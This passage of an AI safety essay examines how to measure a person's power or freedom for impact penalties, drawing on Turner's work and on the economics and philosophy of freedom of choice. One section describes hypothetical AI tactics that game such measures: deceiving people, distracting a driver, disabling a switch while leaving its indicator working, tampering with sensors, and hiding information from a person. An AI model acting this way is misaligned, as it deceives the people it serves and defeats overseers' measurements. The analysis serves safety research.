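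Later versions choose the auxiliary goals less randomly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applies the penalty to SafeLife, a game with many fragile patterns of cells, and uses a single auxiliary goal produced by a program that had learned to compress the game's images. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with evaluators that the designers choose.

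In the comments on Turner's post, riceissa argued that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to judge its impact on people, and that once it had this, a separate theory of impact might add little to safety. Matthew Barnett replied that maximising a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic, while using a slightly wrong function in a penalty might do little harm. Turner agreed, and added that the approach he favoured didn't require value learning, since it would remove the AI's incentive to gain power over people.

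Barnett's position has the best support so far. Relative reachability and random goals prevented damage in small worlds, but the designers had already left out irrelevant details such as dust, so those tests don't show that either method is neutral. The work of Zhang and Shah suggests that partial knowledge of values can help a lot, though only after someone has supplied the features. Tests in small grids can't settle the separate dispute over whether a penalty strong enough to prevent disasters would still let an AI do useful work.

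### Manipulated features and changing concerns

Even a complete list can mislead if the AI can influence how people judge the features on it. John Wentworth, another commenter on Turner's post, pointed out that people's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, which may not exist. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy. An AI that preserves the utility this person expects to attain can do so by deceiving them about ghosts, while one that tries to preserve the ghosts' real happiness has nothing to preserve. Turner added the example of a driver about to realise that their car is heading for a cliff. Realising this would lower the driver's estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI trying to preserve that estimate has a reason to distract them.

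Similarly, an AI could disconnect the ventilation switch but leave its indicator light working, and the person would feel as much in control as before. An overseer would do better to measure the airflow, provided that the AI can't tamper with the sensor. Myers and colleagues warn of a related problem in their own method. An assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its estimate of a person's influence without helping that person.

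People also start to care about new features as they learn. Kaj Sotala, who has written about how people revise their concepts, cites American land law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. Nobody needed to define that height until aeroplanes arrived. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala thinks people settle such cases by asking which new concept best serves the values they already have. Turner wondered how that could work when the values seem undefined too. Sotala answered that the deepest ones, such as feeling safe or loved, usually survive a change in ontology.

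A power score has no such anchor. Suppose the person in the painted room learns that stale air causes their headaches, and the overseer adds ventilation to the list of features. If the ventilation control still works, the person's score rises from 1 bit to 2, even though they can do nothing new. The overseer can correct for this by recalculating earlier scores with the new list. But if the AI has already removed the control, the recalculated scores will show a drop from 2 bits to 1, so an AI rewarded for the score would have a reason to keep the person from learning that stale air causes the headaches.

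## Why a complete ranking needs weights on outcomes

Adding ventilation to the list of features raised the person's score because the measure counted control over any listed feature as extra power. Economists had the same problem when they tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom each set offers, without considering what anyone wants.

### Ranking menus by length

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

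- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three, and it simply counts the options.

The two doors illustrate the proof. Suppose the person behind the left door can make any of three dust patterns, so the menus are {L1, L2, L3} and {R1, R2}. {L1} ties with {R1}, and adding L2 to both means that {L1, L2} ties with {R1, L2}. {L2} also ties with {R2}, and adding R1 to both means that {R1, L2} ties with {R1, R2}. So {L1, L2} ties with the right door's menu. {L1, L3} ranks above {L1}, and adding L2 to both means that {L1, L2, L3} ranks above {L1, L2}. The left door therefore offers more freedom than the right. Replacing options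 one at a time works for menus of any finite length.

Pattanaik and Xu thought the counting rule was so naive that at least one of its axioms had to be rejected. In their example, which van Hees (2004) discusses in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, a person who can travel only by train has as much freedom as one who can travel only by blue car. If both then gain a red car, they remain equally free under the axiom about common additions, although one can now choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colours of car. Pattanaik and Xu blamed that axiom, but the economist Amartya Sen blamed the axiom that any two single options give equal freedom. He found it absurd to say that someone who may walk home normally but not hop is as free as someone who may hop home on one leg but not walk.

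### When a split reverses the ranking

The reversal doesn't depend on these particular axioms. Suppose that each position offers a finite menu of outcomes, any of which the person can bring about for certain, and that a ranking of menus meets four conditions:

1. It compares every pair of menus, and does so transitively.
2. Exchanging the names of outcomes never changes which menu ranks higher, apart from the exchange itself.
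3. Adding an outcome to a menu always moves it up.
4. The same rules apply after someone splits an outcome, with each variant counting as an outcome.

Menus of equal length must then tie. If menu A ranked above an equally long menu B, swapping the names of the outcomes found only in A with those found only in B would turn each menu into the other, so B would also have to rank above A. Longer menus must rank above shorter ones, because removing outcomes from the longer menu until the lengths match produces a tie, and restoring them puts the longer menu above the shorter one.

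Now let menu A have a outcomes and menu B have b, with a greater than b, and suppose B contains an outcome that A lacks. If the person can choose among m variants of that outcome, B's length becomes b − 1 + m, so B becomes longer than A once m is greater than a − b + 1. For the doors, a is 2 and b is 1, which gives the earlier reversal at three patterns. If both menus contain the outcome, the split lengthens them equally and their ranking stays the same.

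The earlier proposals meet these conditions to different degrees when every option is certain:

| Measure | Compares every pair | Treats outcomes alike | Rises with every added outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| POWER with independent, identically distributed rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empowerment when the person can see every difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
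| Individual power with one goal per final result and no mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inclusion of achievable sets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reachability with unequal positive weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Empowerment when the person can't see the dust | Yes | No | No |
| Average best utility under a person's own tastes | Yes | No | No |
| Power over chosen features | Yes | No | No |

The rankings given by the measures in the first four rows can all reverse. Turner's score for correcting an AI meets the same conditions with policies in place of outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom has the same effect for goals, so splitting policies or goals can reverse a ranking too. The dust has no effect on the last three measures only if the person's eyesight, tastes or list of features leaves it out. Unequal weights alone don't prevent a reversal, since the small weights of a thousand variants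 can still add up to a large one.

### Leaving some positions unranked

Giving up the first condition is the fix that requires the fewest assumptions, but inclusion does not rank the two doors, so it cannot help a designer who has to choose between them.

Using the tastes of a reference group makes more menus comparable. The economist James Foster ranked one menu at least as high as another if everyone in the group finds their favorite option on the first at least as good as their favorite on the second. If nobody in the group cares about dust, adding dust patterns to a menu doesn't change its ranking. The two doors remain unranked if some people in the group most want L and others most want R1 or R2.

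Foster also suggested a way to complete this ranking, by counting all the outcomes that a menu matches or beats for every taste in the group. But this makes the ranking depend on the dust again. Suppose the group has three tastes, one for each of L, R1 and R2, and each taste is indifferent between everything else. A menu with a single pattern of L matches all m patterns, because no taste prefers one pattern to another, so its count is m. The right door's count is 2. The left door therefore ranks above the right when m is greater than 2, even if the person has no control over the dust.

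Another approach is to count only options that somebody might choose, but the result depends on how ties are treated. If an option counts whenever it is among the best for some taste, all m patterns count, because they tie for best. If it must be strictly better than everything else on the menu, none of the patterns counts once there are two or more, and the left door's score falls to zero.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden avoided this problem by testing additions one at a time. Adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything already on the menu, and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. A second dust pattern fails this test, so it doesn't increase the freedom the left door offers. But the test conflicts with the rule that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers free insurance to paid insurance. Then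 a menu with both offers more freedom than paid insurance alone, but only as much as free insurance alone. Free insurance alone must therefore offer more freedom than paid insurance alone, although neither leaves the person any choice.

Gustafsson (2019) argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that the conflict persists under weaker conditions. A reasonable person might prefer either to buy insurance or to go without, so having both options offers better freedom of choice than having to buy. Adding free insurance can't make the menu worse. But if everyone ought to prefer free insurance to the other two options, the menu of three is no better than free insurance alone. So being forced to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than being forced to buy it. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. Someone measuring power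 can instead avoid the conflict by giving single outcomes different weights.

### Sharing an outcome's weight

The simplest way to do that is to score a menu by the total weight of its outcomes. Suppose L, R1 and R2 each have a weight of 1, divided among their variants. Adding dust patterns then leaves the left door's score at 1, as it did with weighted reachability.

Nicolas Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy derived such weights from an assumption about scarcity, that reallocating options among people can't give everyone more freedom. They also assumed that adding options to a menu always increases freedom. Any complete ranking of menus that meets both requirements and is the same for everybody can be represented by giving each option a weight and adding up the weights in each menu. The result doesn't determine which of these rankings to adopt.

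Shared weights work well if the person controls all the variants, but badly if the person is stuck with one. Suppose each result can occur with any of 1,000 dust patterns, and each combination gets a thousandth of the result's weight. The person behind the left door can make any pattern and still scores 1. Behind the right door, a caretaker always sweeps the floor, so the person can choose only between R1 and R2, each with a swept floor. Those two variants have a total weight of 0.002. The left door therefore scores 500 times as much as the right, even though it offers only a meaningless choice of dust patterns and the right door offers a choice between results.

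When options are continuous, a ranking needs some way to spread weight over them. Volume is a natural replacement for counting, and Pattanaik and Xu have given axioms that a ranking by volume satisfies. Dividing a range into smaller pieces doesn't change its volume, but measuring the options by a different quantity can. Suppose Ann can cut a square with any side up to 1 metre, and Ben can cut one with any side from 1 to 1.5 metres. Measured by side, Ann's range has length 1 and Ben's has length 0.5. Measured by area, Ann's range still has length 1, but Ben's runs from 1 to 2.25 square metres, so its length is 1.25. Ann therefore has more freedom when squares are measured by side, and Ben has more when they are measured by area, although the squares each of them can cut haven't changed.

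### Making the values of variants move together

If power is measured by average best utility, a subtler fix than dividing a fixed weight is to assume that someone who values one dust pattern highly will probably value the others highly too.

Suppose that with probability ρ a single uniform draw between 0 and 1 sets the utility of every pattern behind the left door, and that otherwise each pattern gets its own independent draw. The correlation between the utilities of any two patterns is then ρ, and the left door's score is

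ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) × m/(m + 1).

The right door has no dust, and R1 and R2 still have independent utilities, so its score stays at 2/3, or about 0.667.

| Correlation | Left door, m = 3 | Left door, m = 1,000 | Patterns needed to overtake the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.999 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 12 |
| 2/3 | 0.583 | 0.666 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | No number is enough |

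With perfect correlation, the left door returns to 1/2 for any m. Preventing a reversal in this example requires a correlation of at least 2/3. Even at 0.6, a dozen patterns are enough to cause a reversal.

This method also handles the swept floor. If all variants of R1 have the same utility, and so do all variants of R2, the person loses nothing by having only one variant of each. If a guard might read the dust as a signal, the measurer can lower the correlation between patterns that send different messages.

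Someone has to supply the correlations. A list of 1,000 outcomes has 499,500 pairs, and the transition function doesn't determine the correlation for any of them. A designer could set them by group, with a high correlation within L and none between L and R1, but deciding which outcomes belong in a group is the same task as deciding which ones to merge. The advantage over merging is that the designer can choose how closely outcomes are related.

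### Diversity instead of number

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, start from a yes-or-no judgement about whether two options are similar. They divide a menu into groups of mutually similar options, using as few groups as possible, and count the groups. The blue car and the red car form one group, and the train forms another. All the dust patterns behind the left door form a single group, so the left door scores 1 and the other door scores 2 for any m.

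In *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe describe three objects where x resembles y in this sense and y resembles z, but x doesn't resemble z. They then need at least two groups, and y can go in either. A yes-or-no judgement of similarity also ignores how different two dissimilar options are. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus would count as just as diverse as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

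He therefore tried to replace the axiom about common additions with one that uses distances. If two menus are equally good, a new option should add more to the menu it is further from. If one menu is already better, and the new option is at least as far from it as from the other, it should remain better after the option is added to both. The new axiom is plausible, but it leads to a contradiction if the distance from an option to a menu is the distance to the nearest item on it.

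Van Hees's example of evenly spaced options is a holiday in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks. One week and four weeks are equal as single options. Adding three weeks to each makes {1, 3} better than {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one than from four. Two weeks is one week away from the nearest item on each of these menus, so adding it makes {1, 2, 3} better than {2, 3, 4}. But if two weeks is added first, {2, 4} is better than {1, 2}, because two weeks is further from four than from one. Adding three weeks to both then makes {2, 3, 4} better than {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the earlier result. The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is complete or transitive. Van Hees proves a similar result for the distance to the furthest item.

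Measuring a menu by the distance between its two most different options avoids this contradiction but ignores the options in between. By this measure, people who may express only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express moderate ones, and more than people who may say anything except the most extreme right-wing opinions.

*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) defines diversity using attributes instead of distances. Each attribute has a weight, and a menu's diversity is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. An attribute counts once, however many options share it. In the paper's example, whales and rhinos are both mammals, so the diversity of the pair is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of being a mammal.

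Suppose ending in L, ending in R1 and ending in R2 are attributes with weight 1 each, and each dust pattern is an attribute with weight δ. The left door, with m patterns, scores 1 + mδ. The right door, whose floor is always swept into one of those patterns, scores 2 + δ. If δ is 0, the doors score 1 and 2 for any m, and the caretaker no longer affects the scores. If δ is 0.001, the left door scores higher once there are more than 1,001 patterns. To prevent this for every m, the measurer has to limit the total weight of all the dust patterns, not just the weight of each one. If a pattern would alert the guard, the measurer can give it an extra attribute with a large weight.

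These weights behave like the tastes in Kreps's theory of flexibility. Each attribute corresponds to a taste that options with the attribute satisfy completely and other options don't satisfy at all. Nehring and Puppe show that the diversity values of all the menus uniquely determine the weights. But those values are difficult to get. With n options there are 2^n − 1 possible attributes, or 1,023 for ten options, because any group of options might have something in common that the rest lack.

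The differences between pairs of options don't always contain enough information, though they would be much easier to ask for, since ten options form only 45 pairs. Suppose three holidays each have two attractions of equal weight. In one brochure, the first and second holidays share a beach, the second and third share a museum, and the first and third share a ski slope. In another brochure, all three have a beach, and each also has an attraction of its own. In both brochures, each holiday in a pair has one attraction that the other lacks, so all the pairwise differences are the same. But the first brochure has three different attractions in total, and the second has four.

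Nehring and Puppe prove that pairwise differences are enough if the attributes nest inside each other, as mammals do within vertebrates, and in some other cases, such as when each attribute covers a continuous stretch of a line. The dust patterns nest inside L if they occur only behind the left door. If the same patterns can accompany every result, they cut across the results, and the measurer has to weigh attributes directly.

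### What counts as one option

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in measuring a person's overall freedom. The main theoretical difficulties include how to individuate, count and weight the available actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*. Hillel Steiner proposed dividing the number of listed actions a person is free to perform by the total number on the list. If the list is L, R1 and R2, the person behind the left door scores 1/3 and the person behind the right door scores 2/3. If L is replaced with three versions of itself, the scores become 3/5 and 2/5.

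Ian Carter, influenced by Steiner, proposed measuring freedom through the physical dimensions of action. He distinguishes actions by where and when they take place, and he also counts combinations of actions. A law against theft doesn't make theft physically impossible, but the threat of prison rules out combining theft with anything a prisoner can't do.

Some refinements of a state representation don't affect comparisons of physical size. If one person can move around a yard twice as large as another's, dividing both yards into smaller squares leaves the ratio at two to one. But physical size often has little to do with importance. Voting for one candidate rather than another may move a pencil mark by only a few centimetres, while a prisoner's daily walk may cover a whole yard. Charles Taylor objected similarly to counting restrictions. Traffic lights stop people far more often than a ban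 on religious worship would, but people don't regard them as the greater loss of freedom. He concluded that freedom must concern actions that matter to human beings.

In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), Carter answers that freedom has two kinds of value. Being free to worship has specific value because of what worship means to people. But having more freedom is also valuable in itself, whatever it is freedom to do, and a measure that weights options by importance can't capture this. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka had argued that once options are weighted by their value, talking about overall freedom adds nothing to a list of the valuable freedoms. Carter agrees about weighted measures, and takes this as a reason to measure freedom without such weights. Matthew Kramer prefers to put physical extent first but use multipliers to adjust for the value of particular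 freedoms. Carter thinks this confuses the two kinds of value again.

His distinction is a good reason not to treat a weighted score as a pure quantity of freedom, but it doesn't make the physical score a better guide to what someone has lost. If an AI took away a person's vote and gave them a larger yard, an overseer would need to know the specific value of each.

Sugden raised the more fundamental worry that every way of measuring quantities of action depends on somebody's values. Carter replies by distinguishing three kinds of measure. A value-free measure has no ethical terms in its definition. A value-neutral one doesn't favour any position in a given set of ethical positions. A value-independent one can be justified without ethical reasons. He claims only that freedom needs a value-free measure, and accepts that there may be ethical reasons for choosing physical dimensions. On this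 view, someone still makes a value judgement, but only once for the whole scale, not for each option.

*Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (Carter, 2004) also suggests that some of the trouble with similar options comes from treating freedom and freedom of choice as the same thing. A person can gain one without gaining the other. A measurer could then say that a new dust pattern gives the person behind the left door something more to do without giving them much more of a choice. But the measurer would have to report two scores, and the doors could rank differently on each.

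Even when a theory specifies which options matter, there may be several correct ways to list them. Gustafsson notes that one person can face the menu {get insurance, skip insurance} and the menu {buy insurance, get free insurance, skip insurance} at the same time. He suggests judging the situation by whichever description offers the most valuable freedom of choice. That may work if dominated and trivial options add no value. But if the measurer only counted options, the same rule would score the left door by the finest available description of the dust.
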